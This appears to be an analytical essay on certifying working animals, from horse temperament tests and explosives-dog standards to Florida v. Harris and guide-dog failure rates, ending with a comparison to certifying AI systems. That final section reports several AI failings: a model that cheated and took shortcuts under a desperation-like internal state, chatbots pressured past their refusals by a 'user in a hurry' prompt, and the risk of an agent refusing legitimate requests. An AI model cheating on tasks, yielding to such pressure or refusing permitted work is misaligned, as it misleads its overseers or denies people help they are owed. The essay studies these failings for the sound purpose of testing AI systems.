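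Axel-Nilsson retested the 17 school horses after three weeks. The 32 measures kept for the main analysis had an average correlation of about 0.59 between the two tests, well above the 0.41 for guide dog puppies. But this average, like the guide dog one, leaves out the measures whose results did not repeat, so it is probably too high.

### Loose, led and ridden

A horse that stays calm on a lead rope may not stay calm under a rider. In *Equine behaviour and heart rate in temperament tests with or without rider* (2011), König von Borstel, Euent and colleagues exposed 65 horses to new or sudden stimuli once while ridden, once while led and once while loose. They varied the order so that practice would not favour one condition.

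On most measures of behaviour, the horses reacted least when they were led. Their reactions under a rider were medium or strong, depending on the measure. Individual horses were only moderately consistent across the three conditions. Repeatability was between 0.30 and 0.45 for the better behavioural measures and below 0.10 for some others, such as how long a horse took to calm down. Heart rate was the most repeatable measure, at 0.57. König von Borstel and colleagues conclude that a rider or handler influences a horse's own temperament without completely masking it, and that riding horses should be tested under a rider.

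Comparisons of behavioural tests with riders' opinions have given mixed results. In *Responses of horses in behavioural tests correlate with temperament assessed by riders*, Visser, van Reenen and colleagues gave 18 adult horses a handling test and a novel object test. The handling results were related to the riders' ratings, but the novel object results were not. By contrast, *Stability over situations in temperamental traits of horses* (1997) reports that horses' reactions to a novel object were related to how nervous they were when ridden. With 18 horses, Visser and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate link.

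### Ten riders on the same ten horses

Many breeding organisations ask a professional to ride a young horse briefly and score its "rideability", meaning how easy and comfortable it is to ride. In *Rider effects on horses’ conflict behaviour, rein tension, physiological measures and rideability* (2020), Christensen, Munk and colleagues had ten professionals ride the same ten dressage horses through the same test. One horse's scores ranged from 1 to 8 on a scale of 1 to 10.

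The riders also affected what they were measuring. Some pulled much harder on the reins than others, and the horses' heart rates and stress hormone levels depended on who was riding. The riders' impressions of the strength of the rein contact were unrelated to the tension that sensors recorded.

Christensen and colleagues conclude that rideability scores have little validity for identifying real differences between horses. Their data suggest a milder conclusion, because some horses did score reliably higher than others. The published statistics imply that one rider's score has a reliability of about 0.44. Averaging the scores of three riders would raise that to about 0.7, and averaging all ten to nearly 0.9. A breeding organisation could therefore make its scores considerably more reliable by sending three riders instead of one.

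Scores seem to depend less on the rider when observers judge a horse's reaction to a particular object. At official breeding tests, professionals rode 224 mares and stallions past a ball, a gate and some noisy cans. Agreement between pairs of judges was about 0.9 or higher. When 133 of the horses repeated the test two to 18 weeks later, the repeatability of their scores was about 0.7. In trials with 1,028 horses, the rider or handler made no difference to most of the scores. Two people may still disagree about whether a horse is pleasant to ride, even if it reacts the same way to a flapping gate with both of them.

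### Choosing police horses

*Automated real-time stress monitoring of police horses using wearable technology* (Norton, Piette and colleagues, 2017) reports that the mounted police in Brussels choose new horses mainly by intuition built on experience. Most of the chosen horses do well, but occasionally the police buy one that never becomes a good police horse. "Occasionally" is too vague to compare with the failure rates of guide dog programmes. Police riders disagreed most about new horses, the ones they have to decide on.

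Attempts to select horses by testing rather than intuition have had little success. For *Developing behavioral tests to support selection of police horses* (2017), Pierard, McGreevy and Geers gave 48 serving Belgian police horses nine tests and compared the well-suited horses with the less-suited ones on 125 measures. Only six measures differed significantly, about as many as would be expected by chance. The tests may distinguish better among new candidates, since the least suitable horses had probably left the service before the study.

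What a horse did just before the test also affected its results. In *Effect of preceding activity and multiple testing of Belgian police horses* (2019), the same researchers tested 30 police horses straight from the stable, after half an hour tied up outside and after half an hour in a paddock. Where the horses had been affected 10 of 17 measures of how they behaved in an empty arena. A certifier could easily control for this by having every horse spend the half hour before the test in the same way.

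Pierard and colleagues let their horses run free in some tests, but police horses never run free on duty. Norton and colleagues therefore tested nine police horses with riders. In one exercise, the horses walked over plastic bottles and through a curtain of plastic strips, passed a barrel as the rider knocked it over, and stood beside a speaker playing whistles, gunfire and explosions. The researchers estimated stress from sensor measurements of heart rate and movement.

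In one of four exercises, the beginner horses that police riders had labelled good spent less time under stress than those labelled bad. But there were only three good beginners and two bad ones, and with four exercises, luck alone would produce at least one result this strong about one time in ten. Because the labels were the riders' own, the sensors may also only have matched the opinions they were supposed to improve on.

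### Horses for therapy

In therapeutic riding, the client may be a stranger to the horse and unable to correct it. *Horse Behavior towards Familiar and Unfamiliar Humans*, a paper on horses for therapy and related services, describes two tests that suit this work. In one, a familiar caretaker holds the horse on a loose rope while a stranger brushes it for a minute. In the other, the horse has to step on colourful rugs to reach a treat.

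Both tests are simple enough for a riding centre to use, but a minute of brushing by a calm adult is weak evidence of how the horse will react when a client screams or slips sideways in the saddle. To validate such tests for therapy, researchers would have to track the horses after they start work and record which ones the staff later withdrew.

### The rider's skill as part of the context

A horse that is safe for an expert may be unsafe for a beginner. Axel-Nilsson notes that most breeding organisations aim to produce high-performance horses for professionals, and that some traits suited to top sport may make a horse dangerous for anyone else to handle. An expert may feel a horse tense up and steady it before it bolts, but a beginner may grab the reins and frighten it further. Axel-Nilsson also cites a study of hospital records which found that misunderstandings between horse and rider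 were an important cause of accidents.

This idea is plausible, but the experimental evidence for it is limited. Christensen and colleagues' experiment used professional riders, so it cannot show how the horses would have behaved with beginners. Axel-Nilsson paired 16 highly experienced students with 16 school horses, and some combinations of rider personality and horse temperament improved the rider's mood more than others. But each combination had only one to three pairs, and the horses rarely misbehaved with any rider.

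A horse's certificate should describe the rider, preferably by what the rider can do. "Suitable for novices" could mean a nervous adult on a first lesson or a teenager who has ridden for a year. A riding school can check "suitable for riders who can stop and turn at a trot, with an instructor present". The German pass names the person who presented the horse, but a buyer who doesn't know that person learns little about their skill.

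Testing whether a horse suits beginners is hard to do safely, because no beginner should ride an unproven horse. A skilled rider could go first and imitate a beginner by sitting unevenly, giving unclear signals and reacting late when the horse shies. Guide dog instructors wear a blindfold for much the same reason. Beginners could then ride the horses that passed, on a lead rope at first. Skilled riders are probably poor at imitating beginners, though, because much of what they do to calm a horse is habit.

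## Handlers, detection dogs and failures after certification

Schemes for explosives dogs test each dog with the person who will work with it, so they don't need an expert to imitate the eventual handler. Britain's *National Canine Training and Accreditation Scheme* (2021), in its version for private security firms, accredits one handler and one dog as a team. A handler may belong to two teams but must qualify with each dog separately, and a dog may belong to only one team. If two handlers at the same firm swapped dogs, neither new pair could work under the scheme until it had passed the test.

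### Why the handler takes the test too

The handler does part of the detecting. The dog smells the explosive, but the handler decides where it searches, notices when it is tired and interprets what it does. A dog may show interest in a spot without giving its full trained response, such as sitting or standing and staring, and the handler then has to decide whether to declare a find. In the British test, the assessor records a miss if the dog shows interest in a hidden sample and the handler ignores it.

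In *You Are Not My Handler!*, nine detection dogs worked with two handlers. They found significantly fewer targets with the second handler, and three would not work for that person at all. The dogs that spent the most time distracted found the fewest targets. Because the study used only two handlers, it can't show whether the dogs needed a familiar person or the second handler was worse at the job. *The Animal Welfare Science of Working Dogs*, a review, notes that studies of this kind are often too small to generalise from. Handlers seem to have little doubt that the handler matters. One interviewed for *Insights from the field* said that a dog, unlike a gun, works differently depending on who is handling it.

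Some of the skill carries over to a new pairing. The British scheme suggests eight to ten weeks of initial training for a new handler, but only three when an experienced handler takes over a dog that has already done the work. The new pair still has to take the whole test.

### What an explosives team has to find

American organisations certify explosives dogs in different ways. The AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Training and Certification of Canine Detection of Explosives* (2021) is an attempt to give them a common test. Every team must detect six explosives: TNT, ammonium nitrate, black powder, double-base smokeless powder, PETN and RDX. The last two are ingredients of many plastic explosives. The certifier can add others, such as homemade peroxide explosives, if the team is likely to encounter them.

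The team searches luggage or parcels, then rooms, then vehicles, and at least one other area, such as an aircraft or an open field. The luggage search must include at least ten pieces, two or more of them containing explosives. The room search must include at least three rooms, one of them blank, with no explosive in it. The handler doesn't know how many samples there are. Without blank rooms, a handler could safely assume that every room contained something and keep the dog searching until it alerted.

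To pass, a team must alert to at least 90 per cent of the samples, with a false alert rate of no more than 10 per cent. The team also fails if the dog bites, scratches or barks at a sample, because doing so could set off a real bomb.

A certifier could include each required explosive once by hiding six samples. The team would then have to find all six, because five out of six is 83 per cent, which is below the pass mark. A team that finds 80 per cent of samples over the long run would still have about a one in four chance of finding all six, so passing with so few samples is fairly weak evidence.

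The certificate names the dog and the handler and lasts for up to a year. The certifying official must not routinely train the team, and the team must train for at least 16 hours a month. Leaking details of the test ends the certificate, but the standard includes little else about what would end it early.

The British rules are more explicit about this. A team that fails any part of an assessment loses whatever remains of its licence and gets one more attempt within 60 days. Between assessments, an instructor or supervisor must withdraw the licence if the team's work falls below the standard. A handler who has been off work for more than 90 days has to qualify again as a new handler. To renew its licence, a team must also have carried out at least four real searches during the year.

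Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues tested 56 working teams from police forces, government and private companies against the American standard (*Explosive detection canines in the field*, 2025). None of the 54 teams that completed at least one full day would have passed. The best team alerted to 88 per cent of the samples, with a false alert rate of 6 per cent. Fifteen teams alerted to fewer than 35 per cent.

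Karpinsky and colleagues suggest that the test may be stricter than those the teams were used to, and that many dogs had rarely trained with some of the explosives, four of which are hard to get or expensive. The dogs' most common false alerts were to marker pens and anti-static bags, which trainers use to label and store explosives. Some dogs had probably learned the smell of the training kit along with that of the explosive.

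Teams that did well on the standard also tended to do well in more realistic searches, such as one for explosives inside a pressure cooker in someone's bag. Karpinsky and colleagues suggest that the standard may therefore predict performance in the field. But they staged these searches themselves over the same two days, with only about five targets per team, so the result mainly shows that teams that do well in one test tend to do well in another.

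### Alerts with nothing to find

In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011) tested whether a handler's expectations affect where a team reports a find. Eighteen drug and explosives detection teams each searched four areas of a church twice, for a total of 144 searches. The church contained no drugs or explosives, so every alert was wrong.

According to UC Davis Health (2011), the researchers told the handlers that each area might contain up to three target scents, and that red paper marked the spot in two areas. They also hid sausages and tennis balls in two areas to tempt the dogs. One area had only the paper, one only the sausages and balls, one both and one neither.

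The handlers reported 225 alerts, and 123 of the 144 searches had at least one. According to the passage quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Drug Detection Dogs*, each of the four areas had about the same number of alerts, but more of the alerts were at the paper than at the hidden sausages and balls. The paper meant something only to the handlers, so they must have affected the result. They may have cued the dogs without realising it, or thought they saw alerts that did not happen.

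The cluster of alerts around the paper is much better evidence of the handlers' influence than the figure of 225. The handlers had reason to expect a scent in every area. With no area where they expected nothing to compare against, nobody can tell how many of the alerts their expectations caused.

DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, point out two other weaknesses in the earlier study. Its handlers had been told where to find a target, whereas handlers on a real search are usually unsure whether one is present. Its researchers also did not record the dogs' behaviour, so we don't know whether the dogs sat down beside the paper or the handlers only said so. A trainer would need to know this to decide whether the dog or the handler needs more training.

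The study was unpopular with dog handlers. Lit later called it "a real career-ender", according to WSIU. K9 Nose Work Blog's *Is your K9 Nose Work dog working you* (2014) describes a test with a contrary result, posted on Roger Abrantes's website, in which dogs found real targets regardless of what their handlers believed. False alerts seemed to rise with the handlers' beliefs, but not by a statistically significant amount.

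DeChant and colleagues ran a more careful follow-up with 20 professional teams and 39 teams that search for scents as a sport. Each team searched three areas, two with one target each and a third with none. About half the handlers knew that there were two targets and that one area was blank. The others knew only that there were three areas.

In the blank area, 40 per cent of the professional handlers and 51 per cent of the sport handlers reported a false alert, and knowing about the blank area made no significant difference. Eight of the sport handlers who knew about it had already found both targets, so they could have worked out that the last area was empty. Two of them still reported an alert there.

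This result is compatible with that of Lit and colleagues, because DeChant and colleagues never told a handler that a target was somewhere it was not. Their two groups of handlers also reported similar expectations of finding something in the last area, so the experiment may hardly have changed what anyone believed. With only ten professionals in each group, it could also have missed a fairly large effect. A false tip can draw alerts to a particular spot, and false alerts are common even without one.

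The videos from the follow-up also show why an assessor should test the dog and handler together. When professional teams missed a target, the dogs had sniffed at it for an average of 9.5 seconds longer than at a similar spot nearby. Many of the dogs had apparently noticed the scent but either gave no clear alert or gave one that their handlers did not recognise.

### Keeping the answer from the tester

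In a single-blind test, the assessor knows where the target is but the handler does not. *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* warns that the assessor's behaviour can reveal the location to both the dog and the handler. For example, an assessor might stop walking or fall silent as the dog gets close.

DeChant and colleagues compare this with Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to have remarkable abilities but was responding to small, unintended movements by the people around it. Even Pfungst, who exposed this, had trouble suppressing such movements. In a double-blind test, as on a real search, nobody present knows the answer.

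Assessors often prefer single-blind tests because they can tell the handler at once whether an alert is correct, so the handler can reward the dog. Someone also has to know where live explosives are. But that person could wait outside and give the answer by radio after the handler declares a find.

The American standard recommends, but doesn't require, at least one double-blind search. The British scheme keeps the answer from the handler but has no such rule for the assessor, although its guidance for trainers explains why they should test double-blind.

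There is little good evidence on how much difference double-blind testing makes. DeChant and colleagues gave 14 professional and 39 sport teams one single-blind and one "double-blind" search and found no significant difference in accuracy. But the judge knew where the target was both times, and only faced a wall during the second search. Behaviorist Book Club summarises a 2026 study by Quigley-McBride and colleagues in which the share of teams that passed fell to between 72 and 88 per cent when nobody knew the answer. That account is second-hand, and most teams still passed. Still, double-blind testing costs so little that a modest chance of a leak is reason enough to use it.

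Making the answer unpredictable also helps. WSIU describes a certifier named Helfers who rolls dice to decide where to hide drugs, which sometimes leaves several searches in a row with none. Some new teams failed when this happened. Helfers thinks the handlers couldn't stop expecting to find drugs, so they kept searching the car until they saw something that wasn't there.

### Florida v. Harris

In 2013 the US Supreme Court considered how far a court could trust a drug dog based on its training and testing. The case began in 2006, when a Florida officer, William Wheetley, stopped Clayton Harris's truck and Wheetley's dog Aldo alerted at the driver's door handle. An alert can give police probable cause, the level of evidence they need to search a vehicle without the driver's consent. Wheetley found none of the drugs that Aldo could detect, but he did find ingredients for making methamphetamine.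 While Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped the truck again. Aldo alerted again, but this time Wheetley found nothing of interest.

According to Justice Elena Kagan's opinion in *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a private company had certified Aldo for one year in 2004, and the certificate had expired the year before the first stop. Aldo and Wheetley did not become partners until 2005, so the certificate would never have covered them as a pair under either of the explosives schemes. Florida law did not require a certificate. The two had taken a 40-hour refresher course together and trained for four hours a week, but Wheetley recorded Aldo's alerts in the field only when they led to an arrest.

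The Florida Supreme Court ruled that this was not enough. In the passage quoted by the privacy organisation EPIC, the court required the state to produce training and certification records, field records that included unverified alerts, and evidence of the officer's training and experience. An officer who had not kept field records could therefore never show probable cause from a dog's alert.

The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. It held that judges should weigh all the evidence rather than work through a fixed list, according to the State of Tennessee's summary, *Florida v. Harris*. A judge can presume that a dog's alert justifies a search if a genuine organisation has certified the dog after a controlled test, or if the dog has recently passed a training programme that tested it. Aldo's expired certificate therefore did not decide the case. A defendant can still argue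 that the test was too easy or that something was wrong with the particular alert. Harris had not challenged Aldo's training at trial.

Kagan's main reason was that nobody can reliably count a dog's errors in the field. If a dog ignores a car that contains drugs, the officer usually lets the car go and never learns of the mistake. If the dog alerts and the officer finds nothing, the drugs may be well hidden, or the dog may have smelled traces of drugs that were there earlier. In a controlled test, the testers know where the drugs are, according to the passage quoted by Courthouse News. The AAFS Standards Board takes a similar view and doesn't allow unconfirmed alerts to count for or against a team's proficiency.

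The best reply on behalf of the Florida court is an invented example. Suppose a dog alerts to 90 per cent of cars with drugs and 10 per cent of cars without them, rates that would just meet the pass mark in the American explosives standard. Police lead it past 1,000 cars, 50 of which contain drugs.

| | Drugs in the car | No drugs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog alerts | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Dog does not alert | 5 | 855 | 860 |

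A judge needs the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, which here is only 45 of 140, or 32 per cent. The real figure may well be higher, because police usually bring out a dog when they already suspect a driver. Finding it requires officers to log every search, because a certifier can't learn it from a controlled test.

Traces of old drugs only partly excuse an alert when the search finds nothing. The dog may have correctly smelled drugs that a passenger carried last week, but the police have still searched a driver who had none.

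Kagan was right that field records can't reveal the five missed cars, and the Florida court went too far in demanding complete records in every case. But a judge who relies on the certificate alone has no evidence of how often the dog's alerts lead to drugs. The UNC School of Government's *Alert by a Trained or Certified Drug Dog Normally Provides Probable Cause* reports law professor Orin Kerr's objection that the Court rejected one fixed test and then created another, based on certification. It also notes that nobody regulates or standardises drug dog testing, so the value of certificates may vary greatly. Karpinsky and colleagues tested explosives teams that were already working, and the results suggest that this is a serious concern.

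### How certified dogs fail in service

The best figures on failures after certification come from guide dogs in Britain. *A New Metric for Quantifying the Relative Impact of Risk Factors* reports that about 70 per cent of qualified dogs reach normal retirement after roughly eight years of work. The charity Guide Dogs withdraws about 14 per cent early for health reasons and 16 per cent for behaviour.

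That 16 per cent is not the error rate of the qualification test, because some of these dogs may have been suitable when they qualified and changed later, for instance after another dog attacked them. Some unsuitable dogs may also stay in work because their owners cope with them or can't bear to give them up.

Many of the health problems also could not have been detected by any test of a young dog. *Paving the Path Toward Retirement for Assistance Animals* cites a study of 7,686 British guide dogs in which disorders of the muscles, joints and nervous system were the most common medical reasons for early retirement. The main diagnoses were arthritis and epilepsy.

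Partnerships between a person and a dog fail more often than the dogs themselves do. *An Investigation of the Complexities of Successful and Unsuccessful Guide Dog Matching* covers 118 such partnerships. Owners had returned 43 of the dogs (36 per cent) before retirement age. Another 32 had retired from old age, four had died in accidents and 39 were still working. The final share of returns could be higher, since some of the working dogs may still be returned.

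A dog may be returned because it was unsuitable, the match was poor or the owner's life had changed, and it may do well with someone else. An organisation that recorded only whether each dog was still working would miss many failed placements, because it would count a rematched dog as a success.

Much less is known about harm. Nobody appears to publish both the number of assistance dogs at work and a count of the bites, road accidents or near misses involving them, and both are needed to work out a rate. Guide Dogs publishes its number of working partnerships, but there seems to be no public count of incidents involving them.

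The British explosives scheme requires better records than this. Firms must log every bite, act of aggression and escape. They must also log every alert on a real search as a threat, a false alarm or a "nuisance alarm", where the dog reacted to a harmless substance similar to an explosive, such as a cosmetic containing peroxide. Assessors can inspect these logs, but no totals appear to be public.

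Some failures go unnoticed. A blind owner may never find out how close a guide dog let a van come. Almost all real searches for explosives take place where there are none, so a dog that had stopped searching properly could still have a field record with no false alarms and no known misses. The only way to identify such a dog is to hide real samples for it to find. A firm could do this during ordinary shifts, without telling the handler on which days.

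Despite these gaps, service records can reveal dangers too rare to appear in an entry test. Suppose a guide dog leads its owner into serious danger on one working day in 100,000. An examiner who watched each dog for a few days would almost never see this. But 3,000 partnerships, each working 250 days a year, would have seven or eight such incidents annually. If owners reported them, a charity could check whether they tended to involve quiet electric cars, older dogs or newly matched pairs.

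Service records can also show when a dog or a partnership begins to have problems, which a test on a single date cannot do. For example, if most behavioural withdrawals came in the first year after qualifying, the charity would know to visit new teams more often. It could also check whether the withdrawn dogs' entry scores had shown any signs of the problems.

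## How far an AI system resembles a working animal

Researchers have compared machines with working animals for more than a decade, mostly to understand how people come to trust a partner whose behaviour they can't fully predict. None of them proposed a certification scheme, but a certifier can learn from their work where the comparison holds and where it fails.

### Trust, testing and refusal

*Human-Animal Trust as an Analog for Human-Robot Trust* (Billings, Schaefer and colleagues, 2012), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, reviews 22 sources on trust between people and animals. It identifies several factors that affect trust in both animals and robots, including how predictable the partner is, how well it performs and how much training the person has had. But most of the sources concerned pets or horses, and trust was often a side issue in them. Where the animal research did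 not cover a factor that matters with robots, such as false alarms, Billings and colleagues conjectured that it matters with animals too, so part of the resemblance is their own assumption.

Phillips, Ososky and colleagues (2012), in *Human-Animal Teams As An Analog For Future Human-Robot Teams*, used animal partnerships as a guide for designing military robots that would be teammates rather than tools. *Human-Animal Teaming as a Model for Human-AI-Robot Teaming* develops the idea. Most people know animals better than robots and can recognise what an animal cannot do, so a robot modelled on an animal might lead them to trust it about as much as they should. It could also mislead them. Billings and colleagues cite research in which people judged an animal or machine by its appearance, whether or not this matched its abilities.

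Abbass, Harvey and Yaxley (2018) have come closest to borrowing an animal test, in *Lifelong Testing of Smart Autonomous Systems*. They describe how testers put an animal in a standard situation, provoke a response and compare it statistically with other animals' responses, a method they credit to researchers such as Serpell and Hsu. Testers work this way because nobody can list in advance everything an animal might do. Abbass and colleagues think the same is true of autonomous systems that keep learning.

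They propose giving the job to other AI programs, which they call watchdogs. A watchdog would feed the system an invented scenario and intercept the response before it could affect the outside world. It could test how a self-driving car would react to a child in the road without using a real child or road. A dog tester can't do this, because a dog responds by acting. The watchdogs would keep testing throughout the system's life, since further learning can remove good behaviour as well as add bad. The proposal describes a design rather than a system in use, and somebody would still have to check the watchdogs, because they also learn.

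In *Springdrift*, Brady (2026) calls the guide dog the most instructive comparison for an AI agent that runs for weeks and remembers its earlier work. Brady wants an agent to refuse to file a fraudulent document as a guide dog refuses to walk into traffic, although the agent's owner could overrule it. The evidence comes from one installation with one operator over 23 days, so nobody knows how reliably such an agent would refuse, or how often it would refuse a legitimate request.

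### Handlers instead of users

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, makes the fullest case for the analogy, mainly with military AI in mind. Wood argues that people who work with opaque, partly autonomous systems should regard themselves as handlers rather than users. Unlike a user, who expects a tool to do what it is told, a handler expects to supervise a partner that usually behaves as trained but may misbehave for reasons nobody fully understands.

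Other writers have compared military AI to child soldiers or centaurs. Wood thinks the child soldier comparison implies too much unpredictability and raises moral problems of its own. The centaur comparison treats the machine as an extension of the person, but an autonomous system may act when nobody is directing it. A trained dog is a better comparison than either.

Wood then argues that trust does not require transparency. People trust one another without seeing into each other's minds, and an opaque system that worked as intended in many varied tests could earn trust too. Wood also draws on Malle and Ullman, who found that when people say they trust someone, they may mean that the person is capable, reliable, sincere or ethical. A weapon that does not strike when civilians are near may hit its targets less reliably but be more ethical. Peacekeepers might distrust a drone that an army at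 war would trust, because their mission is different. These differences support stating on a certificate both the context of use and the quality that the assessor tested.

An instructor who qualifies a guide dog trusts it without ever learning exactly why it stops at a kerb. How much trust is justified depends on the number and variety of the tests. If a dog or an AI system passes a series of independent trials without a single failure, its highest plausible failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence, is about three divided by the number of trials. By this standard rule, a dog that makes 50 perfect road crossings could still fail on up to 6 in 100, and an AI system that completes 3,000 tasks perfectly could still fail on up to 1 in 1,000. The rule assumes that the trials resemble the real work.

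Wood's argument about familiarity is weaker. People who use a machine every day often sense that something is wrong before they can explain it, and Wood thinks AI handlers could develop the same sense. Wood notes that pet owners may trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, despite knowing less about why animals behave as they do, but this doesn't show that the owners' trust is justified. In a footnote, Wood concedes that familiarity may not lead directly to better predictions and that some technical knowledge is also necessary. Research on detection dogs is another reason for caution, because handlers' expectations can affect where their teams report finds.

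A certifier could test whether experience with an AI system helps handlers predict its errors. Before the system attempts a set of tasks, experienced and new handlers would each predict which ones it will get wrong. If the experienced handlers did no better, their confidence would be a reason for closer supervision rather than less.

Wood argues that handlers should be present while a system is in training, so that they see its mistakes and can try to "break" it. An army could arrange this for a system it commissions, but a hospital that rents a general-purpose model can't, because the developer has usually finished training it before the hospital becomes a customer. The hospital's staff could still try to break the configured system before they use it on patients, which is probably more valuable than being present during training.

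Wood also holds handlers responsible for what their systems do, as an army holds a dog handler responsible for deciding when to take off the muzzle. This gives a named person the duty to stop a dangerous operation. Holding handlers responsible is fair only if they have a reasonable chance of foreseeing the danger. Six months of working with a dog helps a handler predict what it will do the next day, but a supplier can replace an AI model overnight. Wood proposes involving handlers in retraining and repairs, which would help only if the supplier agreed.

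People can also grow attached to a system they know well. Wood repeats a report of a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a bomb-disposal robot. Attachment matters for certification because a handler who has grown fond of a system may be slow to report its lapses, just as some guide dog owners can't bear to give up a dog that no longer works well.

### What the certificate would cover

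An assessor can identify the dog being certified by pointing to it. An AI system has no boundary as obvious as a dog's body, and a change to any of its parts can change how it behaves.

Identifying the AI system being tested takes more than the name of its underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos. An assessor who tested Mythos on a request to attack a computer network would learn little about how Fable would respond, and vice versa.

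A product can also contain more than one model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which announced the earlier versions in June, explains that when Fable 5's safeguards catch a query, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), this affects certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Fable's answers). The safeguards took effect in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, but a biology laboratory might trigger them far more often. A certificate for the laboratory's work would have to cover both models and the rule for switching between them.

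How people reach a model also matters, as a dispute before the US midterm elections in November 2026 illustrates. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products on questions that voters commonly type into Google. Its founder, Gardner (2026), reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9 per cent of the answers on how to vote in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate. Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

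McQue (2026) covered the problem for the American broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises the NPR story, Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the research used the company's developer interface. The nonprofit answered that it had checked Claude's responses through that interface against those on the web and found them comparable.

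The nonprofit's comparison was internal, and Anthropic said only that safeguards "may" have been off, so it is hard to know who was right. Either way, voters needed to know how often Claude was wrong on the website they were using. An assessor could have measured this by testing Claude through the website and recording which safeguards were on.

Instructions are easier to change than any other part of an AI system. xAI attributed Grok's extremist posts in 2025 to outdated instructions. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic had recently revised the default instructions on Claude's website to improve how it responds to people asking for voting advice. Such a revision could make an earlier test out of date even though the model had not changed.

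Data sources can change without any action by the operator. *The Washington Post* asked six chatbots for voter guides covering addresses in every American county (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). Many errors came from websites with false information that appeared to be AI-generated. Chatbots' choice of sources can also shift quickly. Over the period that Gardner describes, AI products cited social media slightly more often than campaign websites, but in October alone they cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often as social media. A chatbot that passed a test in September might have relied on quite different evidence a month later.

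An AI system's tools and permissions determine how far the effects of an error can spread. Brady's system divides its work among helper agents, one of which can send email, but only to addresses on a fixed list. If the owner removed that restriction, the same model with the same instructions could send a private document to a stranger. Another helper had a tool for asking the human operator questions, and in March 2026 its requests entered the main program as though the operator had typed them. Helpers in the current design do not have that tool.

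Memory can change an AI system's behaviour while everything else stays the same. After several failed attempts to delegate programming work, the Springdrift agent stored a lesson about giving more precise instructions and applied it the next time. The passage of time also has an effect, because by default the software halves the confidence assigned to a stored fact every 30 days. A fact at 80 per cent confidence falls to 40 per cent after 30 days and 20 per cent after 60.

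A mistake in the software around a model can disable the whole system. On 5 April 2026, a bug introduced in a change to that software made Springdrift's output filter reject every reply, even one-word replies. According to the agent's log, the rejected replies were coherent, so a test of the language model alone would probably have found nothing wrong. The error was easy to spot because all the replies stopped. If the bug had made the filter accept everything, the system would have seemed to work normally until it produced something harmful.

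### Differences that help and hurt

The contrast with dogs affects nearly every stage of certification.

| | Guide dog | AI system | Effect on certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | One body | Any number | Allows risky tests on a spare copy, but spreads faults |
| Repeated tests | Remembers earlier ones | Tester can restore a saved state | Helps |
| Number of trials | Dozens | Thousands | Helps, especially with rare failures |
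| Internal evidence | Very little | Logs, and sometimes the model's internal activity | Helps if the assessor has access |
| Speed of change | Usually slow | Can change overnight | Hurts |
| Human experience | Thousands of years | A few years | Hurts |
| Deliberate attacks | Rare | Common for some uses | Hurts |

An assessor can use spare copies of an AI system to find out safely whether the final examination is too strict, which a guide dog charity can't do. For example, the assessor could have a rejected system draft answers to real enquiries for a month, without sending them to anyone, and count the mistakes. The same method would show how often the examination passes a bad system.

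Restoring a saved state doesn't restore everything an AI system depends on. An operator can reload the instructions and memory, but not the internet as it was last month, and a supplier may have withdrawn the old model. Abbass and colleagues also point out that a complex system may depend on other companies' software, whose internal state the tester can't observe. The same input may then produce a different output for no visible reason.

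Limited access also restricts how far an assessor can inspect an AI system. Springdrift records every call to the language model and every use of a tool, so an investigator can trace a decision step by step, whereas a dog leaves no such record. But Brady has no access to the model's internal activity and has to infer pressure on the agent from signs such as repeated failures. Brady acknowledges that this method misses pressure when the model still produces clean output. A model's developer could examine its internal activity, but an assessor who rents the model over the internet usually couldn't.

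An instructor with long experience of dogs can guess how a dog will behave in situations that the tests didn't cover. A dog that is calm beside lorries will probably be calm beside buses. Such guesses are harder to make about AI. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 turned the famously difficult proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours. Yet in an election test a few weeks before their release, Claude gave the wrong voter registration deadlines for a district in Michigan. The test may have used a different Claude model, but the company that built systems capable of the first task had also built one that failed at the second. An assessor should therefore test the actual job and be reluctant to infer success at it from success at something harder.

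AI systems also fail for different reasons than animals do. Wood contrasts an animal's fear or frenzy with programming errors, bad or deliberately poisoned training data, and electronic attacks. Billings and colleagues similarly argue that animals have an instinct for self-preservation, while robots act on their designers' intentions.

That line is less clear for today's language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Brady cites research in which Anthropic found patterns inside a model that work somewhat like emotions, though nobody set out to create them. One that resembled desperation made the model more likely to take shortcuts and cheat on its task. This shows that a model can have tendencies its designers never intended, though not that it feels anything. Testing a model under pressure may therefore be useful.

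The provocations should still be based on the ways AI systems fail. An assessor can test a horse by opening an umbrella, but testing a chatbot takes something like an impatient user or a misleading web page. When NPR's reporters tested five chatbots, all five at first declined to recommend candidates, according to Bot Mutiny. An assessor who stopped there would have passed all five. The reporters then wrote that the voter was "in a hurry", and after two or three prompts four of the five supplied lists for at least some of the invented voters.

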